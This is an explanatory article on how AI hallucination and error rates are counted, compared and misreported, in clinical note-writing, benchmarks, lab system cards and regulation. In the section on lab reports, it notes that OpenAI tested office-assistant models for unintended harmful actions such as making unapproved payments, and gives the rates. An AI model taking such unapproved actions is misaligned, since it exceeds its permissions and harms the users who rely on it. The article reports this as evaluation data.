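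A weighted score produces a ranking of models. If a minor error counts as 1 point and a major error counts as w points, a model's score is its number of minor errors plus w times its number of major errors, and a lower score is better.

| Weight of a major error (w) | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 120 | B |
| 10 | 400 | 300 | B |
| 20 | 500 | 500 | Equal |
| 50 | 800 | 1,100 | A |

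The ranking reverses at a weight of 20, because A makes 200 more minor errors and B makes 10 more major ones. A developer who chose the weight after seeing the results could make either model win.

Expected harm per use replaces the chosen weights with estimates of what happens after an error. For each kind of error, the evaluator multiplies three numbers and then adds up the results:

Expected harm per use = sum of (errors per use × chance that nobody catches the error × chance that an uncaught error harms someone)

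Suppose that 20% of major errors go uncaught and that a tenth of those harm a patient. Suppose also that one minor error in 10,000 harms a patient, for instance because a wrong initial leads a nurse to the wrong record. A's errors then harm 2.3 patients per 10,000 notes and B's harm 4.1. But in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription, only 1% of major errors might go uncaught. A's errors would then harm 0.4 patients per 10,000 notes and B's would harm 0.3, so the ranking reverses although neither model has changed.

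This measure is the most useful of the three for a hospital, but the hardest for a developer to publish, because it depends on who checks the notes. It also counts a rash and a death as one harmed patient each, and giving the death more weight would again require choosing weights. A developer can still publish the number of errors in each class, and each hospital can apply its own estimates.

### Inventions and omissions in 450 notes

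Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes from 18 experiments with GPT-4. Two doctors reviewed each note against the consultation transcript, and a senior doctor settled disagreements. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, so this label measured faithfulness to the transcript. They marked a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

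| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the fault | 191 | 1,712 |
| Denominator | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Share judged major | 84 of 191 = 44% | 286 of 1,712 = 17% |
| Major errors per sentence | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the published omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate. This is because hallucinations were counted per sentence of the notes and omissions per sentence of the transcripts, which had almost four times as many sentences. For major errors, the hallucination rate is higher, even though the average note had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That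 is true of a single error, but the omissions could still do more harm in total.

The 3.45% omission rate also depends on how much of a consultation is small talk, because the denominator includes every sentence in the transcript. If only 30% of those sentences contained something that belonged in the note, the omission rate among them would be 11.5%.

Two of the experiments show that the ranking of prompts can depend on whether omissions count. Each used a different prompt for the same 25 consultations. The first prompt led to 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the second to 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first is better if only hallucinations count, but the second is better overall unless one major hallucination is worse than ten major omissions. The samples are small, so although the second prompt led to no major omissions in 25 notes, the true rate could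 be as high as 11% of notes, at 95% confidence.

Researchers comparing a model with people also have to count the same severity classes for both. Asgari and colleagues report that they brought major errors below the rates in human notes, but the human rates they cite, an average of one error and four omissions per note, are not limited to major errors. With minor omissions included, the first prompt produced 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is much closer to the human average of four.

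Everyone who wrote the study worked for Tortus AI, which sells note-writing software. They tested only GPT-4, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

### The hospital tool's 12%

A preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues reported a much higher figure in 2026 for Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patients' hospital records. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 "atomic content units" (small pieces of information) and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. The 12% in the title is therefore a share of pieces of information, not of summaries, patients or time. The average summary had about 60 pieces, of which the detector flagged about seven. A wrong admission date and a wrong drug count equally in this figure.

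The researchers validated the detector against doctors' judgments on five summaries, and the two agreed on 96.95% of 295 units, leaving nine disagreements. Assuming the same pattern held throughout, the true error rate would be about 9% if all nine were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed errors.

The 12% and the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found do not show that one product is eight times worse than the other, because a sentence often contains several pieces of information and the studies used different records and graders. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analyzed the risk to patients.

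The hospital tool also used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. The share of notes left unused is not an omission rate. Hospital notes repeat each other heavily, and Fox and colleagues cite research that found 54% to 78% duplication between successive notes. A tool could therefore skip most notes and lose little information, though a single skipped note could contain the only mention of an allergy.

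### A denominator for missing facts

A claim error rate cannot include omissions, because its denominator contains only the claims that the model made. Omissions need a denominator of facts that should have appeared:

Omission rate = missing facts / facts that should have appeared

In diagnosis, a missing fact corresponds to a false negative and a false claim to a false positive. A doctor who diagnoses only the most obvious cases will raise few false alarms but miss many patients. A model can improve its claim error rate in the same way. Suppose a consultation produces 20 facts that belong in the note:

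| | Full note | Short note |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recorded correctly | 18 | 10 |
| Facts recorded wrongly | 2 | 0 |
| Facts missing | 0 | 10 |
| Claim error rate | 10% | 0% |
| Omission rate | 0% | 50% |

The short note has a claim error rate of zero because the model left out everything it was unsure of. Abstaining on a question has a similar effect on the rate, but people can see an abstention. If a note does not mention allergies, a later reader cannot tell whether the patient has none, the doctor forgot to ask or the model dropped the answer. The largest group of errors Fox and colleagues found included notes that recorded a prescription but left out the patient's answer about allergies.

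Counting only invented facts can also make models look as accurate as doctors, or more accurate, when the models omit more. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, notes written by doctors had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* describes a study of 100 hospital stays in which models and doctors invented facts about equally often, but the models left out more.

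Deciding which facts should appear is difficult because a summary has to leave things out, and Asgari and colleagues note that the right amount of detail depends on the context and the reader. Grading models also have difficulty detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the audit by Fox and colleagues, recommends giving the grader a list of expected facts and asking for a verdict on each one. This works less well when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues checked a sample of 40 omissions that their AI reviewers had rejected and found that 10 had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere. Evaluators therefore have to state whether a misplaced fact counts as recorded, such as an allergy mentioned only in the patient's history.

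Many audits of scribes instead publish the share of errors that are omissions. This share was 23% in Fox and colleagues' audit and ranged from 54% to 86% in the audits they compare it with. It differs from an omission rate because it rises when a scribe makes fewer errors of other kinds, even if the number of omissions stays the same. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the one earlier study that also counted by note.

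### Harm that occurred and harm that might

Medicine grades the harm from an error separately from the error itself. NCC MERP (2022), a US council on medication errors, publishes an index with nine categories:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
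| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed intervention to stay alive |
| I | Death |

The index classifies an error by whether it reached the patient and how much harm followed, so the same mistake can fall into different categories. A tenfold overdose is a B if a pharmacist catches it, a C if the patient takes it without ill effects, and an I if it may have contributed to the patient's death. Categories E, F and G likewise require only that the error may have contributed to the harm. The index treats every omission as reaching the patient, so a forgotten dose is at least a C.

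Grading errors by the harm they caused shows a hospital where its safeguards fail, but the grades also depend on luck. AI developers rarely learn what happened to people who relied on a false answer, so they usually have to grade potential harm instead. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, graded the potential harm of errors in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries, 42% contained hallucinations, 47% left out relevant information and 33% had no errors. The average potential harm of an error was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. Reporting only the share of summaries with errors would make the tool look more dangerous than the harm scores suggest, and reporting only the average score would hide the three worst errors.

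Asgari and colleagues combine potential harm with frequency in a grid, as makers of medical devices do. The "medium" likelihood band covers 10% to 60%, so an error could become five times as common without moving to a higher band.

None of these measures takes account of what would have happened without the model. The number needed to harm, a common statistic in drug trials, does. It is the number of people who must receive a treatment for one additional person to be harmed:

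Number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the treatment − risk without it)

Suppose errors in notes harm 30 of every 10,000 patients when a model drafts them and 20 of every 10,000 when doctors write their own. The difference is 0.1 percentage points, or one extra injury for every 1,000 patients, so the number needed to harm is 1,000. The model's notes harm one in every 333 patients, but two-thirds of those injuries would have been expected if doctors had written the notes. If the model's notes harmed 15 of every 10,000 patients instead, using the model would prevent one injury for every 2,000 patients.

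The calculation needs a comparison group, a definition of harm and a follow-up period. A trial would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 30 and 20 per 10,000 patients.

### When graders disagree about severity

Critics can object that severity is too subjective to measure. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, a doctor graded 20 omitted facts on a three-grade scale, giving 14 the same grade as the study and the other six a grade one step away. When the same doctor graded 20 real errors from the scribes, 16 grades matched the study's and four were more serious. A second doctor, grading a different sample, tended to give less serious grades than the study. The reviewing models also rated only 2 of 44 invented dates as highly important, although 12 of the 44 were critical under the study's clinical criteria.

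People may not agree on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The NCC MERP index has a similar problem. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) noted that people could read some of the index's categories as substantially the same.

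The share of errors that are serious also depends on which errors evaluators discard before grading. After removing the errors that their reviewing models rated unimportant, Fox and colleagues classed 77% of the errors they graded as critical, far more than the 44% and 17% that Asgari and colleagues judged major.

People disagree about how severe different errors are, but weighting all errors equally is also a judgment about severity. It treats a wrong initial and a wrong dose as equally serious, which few doctors would defend. Evaluators can reduce disagreement by using written criteria and two independent graders, and can publish how often the graders agreed.

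They can also test whether disagreement about severity would change the result. Suppose a second doctor reclassified 5 of model B's 20 major errors as minor. The two models would then tie if one major error counted as much as 39 minor ones, up from 20. A hospital that considers a major error 100 times as bad as a minor one would still choose model A, but one that considers it 30 times as bad would switch to B.

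## How readers misread error rates

News stories and product announcements often give an error rate without its denominator, so readers have to guess what it is a percentage of. Psychologists who study risk have tested ways to present such figures more clearly, with mixed results.

### "Of the time"

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", citing AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the guessing rate, which covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. A rate of 4.2% means that the model gave a wrong answer to about 4 in 100 of those questions, and to a smaller share of all questions.

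The figure also seems to belong to a different model. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, and Argon's accuracy was at most about 48%. If the figure is Argon's, the model gave wrong answers to about 2.2% of all questions, so "4.2% of the time" is nearly twice its error rate. Carbon failed to answer about 41% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of those, or about 4.5% of all questions, so the phrase happens to be nearly right for Carbon.

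Voss also writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on "roughly 22%" of complex questions, again using AA-Omniscience data. If this is another guessing rate and Grok answered, say, 40% of the questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to only about 13% of all the questions.

The same mistake occurs in medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the false omission rate as the proportion of AI results "that AI incorrectly flagged as negative". The term means the share of *negative* results that are wrong, or one minus the negative predictive value. If software reads 1,000 scans and marks 200 as negative, 10 of them wrongly, its false omission rate is 10/200, or 5%, while Brown's description gives 10/1,000, or 1%.

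### Responses read as facts, and claims read as responses

Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 31.4% of chatbot responses, but only about 20% of responses conflicted with facts. A reader could easily take the 31.4% to mean that nearly a third of what chatbots write is false. If every response had ten claims, 2% to 20% of claims would be false, depending on whether each response that conflicted with facts contained one false claim or ten.

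Readers also make the opposite mistake of treating a change in false claims as a change in responses that contain them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (May 2026) reported that ChatGPT's new default model made "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes prompts. The website TokenFeed wrote that the model "makes things up 52.5 percent less often" on medical, legal and financial questions.

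Suppose each response has ten claims, errors are independent, and the claim error rate fell by 52.5%, from 10% to 4.75%. The share of responses with an error would then fall from 65% to 39%, a reduction of 41%. If the claim error rate had started at 0.5% and fallen by the same 52.5%, the reduction would be 52%, and TokenFeed's wording would be nearly right.

### Hard questions read as everyday use

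AA-Omniscience can't establish the lowest error rate a real product could reach, because its questions are hard by design and models answer them without searching the web. Voss therefore misreads the 4.2% in calling it a "meaningful error floor for any production deployment". A help-desk chatbot with the right manual might have a much lower error rate, and a model writing long reports from outdated documents might have a much higher one.

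The GPT-5.5 Instant figures also come from selected prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the high-stakes set as "difficult medical, legal, and financial prompts" and states that the results "do not reflect production prevalence". The launch announcement leaves out the word "difficult". The headline of DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* includes "52.5% fewer hallucinations" but leaves out both "difficult" and the subjects, although the article mentions the subjects. Someone who asks ChatGPT an easy question about a common painkiller cannot tell from the headline how much their risk of getting a hallucinated answer has changed.

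### What "52.5% fewer" leaves out

Readers cannot tell from a relative reduction how many errors a model made before or how many it still makes. The text of OpenAI's announcement gives no starting rates, though the system card has a chart of error rates for each set of prompts. The table applies the same reduction to two possible starting rates.

| | Starting at 10% | Starting at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
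| Claim error rate after the cut | 4.75% | 0.24% |
| False claims per 1,000, before and after | 100 → 47.5 | 5 → 2.4 |
| Claims read for each false claim avoided | 19 | 381 |

The last row corresponds to what doctors call the number needed to treat. A lawyer who reads hundreds of claims a day would notice the improvement in the first column, but in the second they might read for a day or more before the new model produced one fewer false claim than the old one.

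A larger relative cut can prevent fewer errors if it starts from a lower error rate. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. If GPT-5.3 Instant had a claim error rate of 10%, and OpenAI's tests stayed the same, the earlier 52.5% cut would have lowered the rate to 4.75% for GPT-5.5 Instant, removing 52.5 false claims per 1,000. The 60% cut would then have lowered it to 1.9%, removing only 28.5 per 1,000.

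The phrase "fewer hallucinated claims" is also ambiguous, because the number of false claims falls when a model writes less. DataNorth reports that GPT-5.5 Instant's responses have roughly 30% fewer words than its predecessor's. If they also had 30% fewer claims, a 52.5% drop in the number of false claims would mean the claim error rate fell by only 32%. But on the health questions in HealthBench, the new model's answers were 11% longer. If the high-stakes answers had 11% more claims, the claim error rate would have fallen by 57%.

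The system card measures the percentage of claims with an error, so the 52.5% is probably a cut in that rate. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by giving the number of false claims per 1,000 for both models.

### A 30% chance of rain

People misread weather forecasts in much the same way. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast means. Participants chose between rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, and rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean.

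About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct meaning, but only between a fifth and a third of the people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. In each of the four European cities, the most common answer was "30% of the time", and the correct meaning was the one people most often rejected as the least appropriate. A few people in New York and Berlin thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

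People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct meaning (the correlation was 0.2). The Dutch weather service's website made things worse by explaining the percentages partly as the forecaster's certainty and partly as how much of the country would get rain. Americans make these mistakes too. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn said that many people think a 20% chance of rain means it will rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

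Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the misreading of percentages to a missing reference class, the set of cases that a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem from the antidepressant Prozac. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When he instead said that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, patients seemed less anxious. "Hallucinates 4.2% of the time" also lacks a reference class, since readers could take it to refer to questions, answers, sentences or days.

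The misreading made little difference to when people planned to take an umbrella. Those who understood the forecast would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to region. Misreading an error rate may matter more to an editor. If 5% of claims are wrong and each response contains ten claims, an editor who thinks the 5% refers to responses would plan for 5 corrections in 100 responses instead of about 50.

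### Natural frequencies

A natural frequency is a count within a larger group, such as "15 of the 30 people with cancer". In the standard experiment on this format, people read facts about a medical test and work out its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. One problem uses a stool test for colorectal cancer. In percentages, 0.3% of people have the cancer, and the test flags 50% of those who have it and 3% of those who do not. In natural frequencies, 30 of every 10,000 people have the cancer and 15 of them test positive, as do 300 of the 9,970 people without it. The answer is 15 out of 315, or about 5%, and it is much easier to find from the natural frequencies.

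Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, gave four diagnostic problems to 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf. The physicians answered correctly in 10% of cases when the information was presented as probabilities and 46% when it was presented as natural frequencies. Later, *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reported similar improvements among medical students, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reported them among managers.

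| Participants | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 10% | 46% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Average in a 2017 meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

The last row comes from Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs's review of two decades of experiments, as reported in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). An earlier version of the review, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), analyzed 90 effects from 30 papers and found that the advantage of natural frequencies was smaller when both versions of a problem came with a diagram.

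The average success rate rose sixfold, but three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the problem hard again. They suggest that German schools train students to do this. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped students who were already good with numbers.

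Teaching can have a larger effect than format alone. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant before they learned to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, and 87% could afterward. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, a 2026 review by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, puts typical accuracy with natural frequencies at 20% to 50%. It adds that training and visual aids also improve results when problems use probabilities.

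These experiments are only indirect evidence about how people read error rates, because participants had to calculate a new figure from several others, while someone reading that 5% of claims are false has nothing to calculate. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) discusses two publications from the same year that seemed to disagree. One concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, and the other that natural frequencies were not the best way to present the benefits and harms of a treatment. Gigerenzer attributes the contradiction to different definitions of "natural frequencies".

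*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reports that performance dropped sharply when a problem took more than one step of arithmetic, so whoever publishes an error rate should do the arithmetic for readers. In *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, people did worse with frequency questions than with probability questions when the question used a different total from the data, so a statement of an error rate should use one total throughout.

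### One result rewritten

Artificial Analysis publishes Gemini 4 Carbon's result on AA-Omniscience as a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. As counts, with the 3,000 questions scaled down to 1,000, it becomes:

> Out of every 1,000 hard questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 585 correctly and about 45 wrongly. It gave a partly correct answer or no answer to the other 370. The model answered from memory, without web search.

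Readers no longer need to know what the 11% is a share of, because they can see how often the model was right, wrong or neither.

Someone who already has an answer from the model needs a different reference class: *of 1,000 full answers to questions like these, about 70 are wrong*. This count excludes questions that the model declined or answered only partly. Readers need to know what "questions like these" are to understand either statement, so a publisher should print a few examples next to both.

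### Whether people act on accuracy figures

No published experiment seems to have tested how people interpret a language model's error rate, or whether they check its answers more carefully after seeing it. Studies of other AI systems suggest that stated accuracy figures have little effect.

The closest study, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), asked 94 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same man. Participants thought they were getting advice from three algorithms: one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. All the advice came from a single algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. The instructions explained that accuracy meant the percentage of all matching decisions that were correct, so participants had the reference class.

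People did about equally well with all three labels, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, only 14 of the 192 pairs came with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on how often people caught the algorithm's mistakes.

A probability for each case might be more useful than an overall figure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people's accuracy rose from 25% without AI to between 54% and 61% with it. Accuracy was highest when people saw the AI's probability for each case alongside its prediction, but not significantly higher than with the prediction alone. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for those who saw explanations written by a language model. The study reports this last difference only descriptively, so a larger study needs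 to test it.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that general warnings had a limited effect. Of the people who received a warning, 93% said they noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 82% of the others. Among those who noticed errors, the two groups' estimates of the error rate (24% and 21%) did not differ significantly.

Error rates changed opinions in a study that Brown University described, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, neither the radiologist nor the AI had found a patient's brain bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did among those who were told the AI's false omission rate. The verdicts don't show whether participants understood that rate.

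People may learn more from a system's mistakes than from its published accuracy. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites research in which people relied more on advice from a more accurate model and reacted strongly when a system failed. But people rarely recognize a false statement in fluent text until someone checks it. According to a survey cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), fewer than one in three users verify AI output. This is a share of users, and the share of answers that get verified could be higher or lower.

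## What labs publish and what rules require

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which error rates to publish. Laws in Europe and the United States can punish false accuracy claims, and some require companies to explain the measure they use, but they don't specify which unit to use.

### Four labs compared

In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often the model's responses contain an error. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model answers factual questions correctly, answers them wrongly or abstains. Google's cards are brief. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) lists six areas of testing, including reasoning and coding but not factual accuracy. But Google runs a public set of factual tests, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published results on short factual questions in its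 January 2025 paper on R1.

| Document | What it counts | Questions | Abstentions | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Responses with any error; responses that repeat the flagged error | Conversations that users flagged | No rule given | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Questions | Factual questions | Separate from wrong answers | Off |
| Google, FACTS | Correct results | Four test sets | No credit | On in one test set |
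| DeepSeek, R1 | Questions answered correctly | SimpleQA and a Chinese version | No credit | Off |

How a lab counts abstentions can decide whether a new model looks better than the old one. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its "net accuracy score" was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, wrong answers increased slightly more than right ones. If the lab had published only accuracy, the new model would have looked better.

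DeepSeek's R1 answered 63.7% of the Chinese questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the older V3. DeepSeek said that safety training had made R1 refuse some questions, and that its accuracy would otherwise have been above 70%. Treating the other 36.3% as R1's error rate would therefore count refusals as false answers.

Google's overall score is the average of four tests: answering questions from a supplied document, about images, from memory, and with a search engine. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8 overall, with 69.0 on documents and 46.1 on images, so its average on the other two was about 80. For someone who never uploads images, the average of the other three tests, about 76, is more useful.

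The severity of an error matters more in long responses than in answers to short questions, which are usually either right or wrong. OpenAI's current measure covers long responses but has no severity rule.

OpenAI's text on hallucinations doesn't identify the grader or give confidence intervals, although the same card gives 95% intervals for its results on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Google reports intervals for its factual tests, such as ±2.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro on documents.

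Another part of the Astra card shows how a lab could report results with search on and off. OpenAI tested whether models working as office assistants caused unintended harm, such as making an unapproved payment. It ran the test with and without the instructions that users get by default. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 18.8% without the instructions and 8.0% with them, while Astra's was 3.4% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore 5.5 times Astra's without the instructions and 2.7 times with them. A customer who saw only the results without the instructions would have expected a ratio about twice the one users get.

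The labs' measures also change over time. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again reports hallucinations in cases that users flagged, and another card, for GPT-6.2, followed in November. The Astra card has a dated change log, which helps readers tell corrected figures from new results. It shows that OpenAI corrected its HealthBench results on September 22 because of a configuration mistake.

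### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies is a Texas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. In August 2023, it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The top of the press release gave a hallucination rate of "<.001", and the text gave a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. Both mean less than one in 1,000, but only the second is limited to severe hallucinations. The chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said the company was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries.

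The rates that Texas later investigated were a hundred times lower than the one from 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised that "critical" hallucinations occurred at a rate below 0.001% and "severe" ones at a rate below one in 100,000, which is again the same number. The 2023 figure, ".001", has the same digits as "0.001%" but no percent sign. In a million summaries, the 2023 figure would mean up to 1,000 with a severe hallucination, and the later one up to ten. A hospital could not have told from the advertisements whether the software had improved a hundredfold.

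"One in 100,000" also needs a unit. In 2023 the company wrote about 14 summaries per patient. If each error affects a different patient and the 100,000 are summaries, the advertised limit allows a severe hallucination for one patient in about 7,200. If the 100,000 are separate facts, and each summary contains 60 of them, as summaries from the Epic hospital tool do, the limit allows one for every 120 patients.

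Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company on September 18, 2024. In a press release, his office called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. The release does not give a corrected rate, so the public cannot tell how far off the advertised one was. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the investigation included an interview and extensive written evidence about how the company classified hallucinations and calculated its rates.

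The settlement rests on a state consumer-protection law from 1973. According to Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024), the company agreed to:

- disclose the definition of any metric it uses in marketing and the method of calculating it, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims;
- avoid false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, testing methods or the definitions of its metrics;
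- give customers documentation on the product's training data or models, intended purpose, known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

The settlement imposed no fine. Its duties run through 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). It defines hallucination broadly, as output that is "incorrect or misleading" (quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*).

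The first term is the most relevant to other companies. It still lets the company count errors per fact, per summary or per patient, and set its own threshold for "severe", as long as the company explains what it did. The term offers a choice between disclosure and an audit, so it might even let a company with an auditor's approval advertise a rate without defining it.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. It added that there was no industry-wide system for classifying the risk of hallucinations in hospital summaries.

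The company has a point about the missing standard. Abridge, which also sells software for clinical notes, classes an unsupported claim as major if most clinicians would agree that it would "most likely" harm care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. Asgari and colleagues required only that an error *could* change the patient's diagnosis or management. A wrong detail that has a slight chance of leading a doctor to order another test would be major under their definition but probably not under Abridge's.

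Even without a standard, the company's own method is open to question. Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it selected summaries at random, had an "adversarial AI" flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and sent those to a doctor. If the doctor saw only the flagged summaries, the count left out any hallucination that the AI missed. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 would also take hundreds of thousands of cases, however well the AI detected hallucinations.

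### Rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to publish an error rate. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that may affect it. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan, as well as many medical devices that use AI. An ordinary chatbot is not classed as high-risk simply because it makes factual errors.

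Neither article prescribes a unit. Suppose a company sells software that summarizes job applications. It finds that 2% of the claims in the summaries are false and 18% of the summaries contain at least one false claim. The company could declare an accuracy of 98% or 82%, and either seems to satisfy the text. Article 15 asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so later standards could narrow the choice.

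The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for duties covering most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Makers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to document their testing and evaluation results, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see. That duty does not prescribe a unit for factual errors either.

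The United States relies mainly on general laws against deceptive advertising. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of exaggerating the accuracy of its tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado advertised an accuracy of 98%, but the FTC said that independent tests on general-purpose text had found only 53%. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool was trained to classify academic writing. The final order bars Workado from claiming that such a product is effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence, but does not specify which rate companies should calculate.

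NIST, the US standards agency, published two documents on AI evaluation in early 2026. The draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* advises evaluators to define what they want to learn before choosing a benchmark, and to report their settings and the uncertainty of their results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent.

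The second document is relevant to confidence intervals. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions 50 times and always gets the same 90 right and the same 10 wrong, so its error rate on that test is exactly 10%. If the 100 questions are a random sample of a larger set, the error rate on the larger set could be 6 points higher or lower, and running the same questions again would not reduce that uncertainty. An evaluator who treated the 5,000 answers as independent would publish an interval of less than ±1 point.

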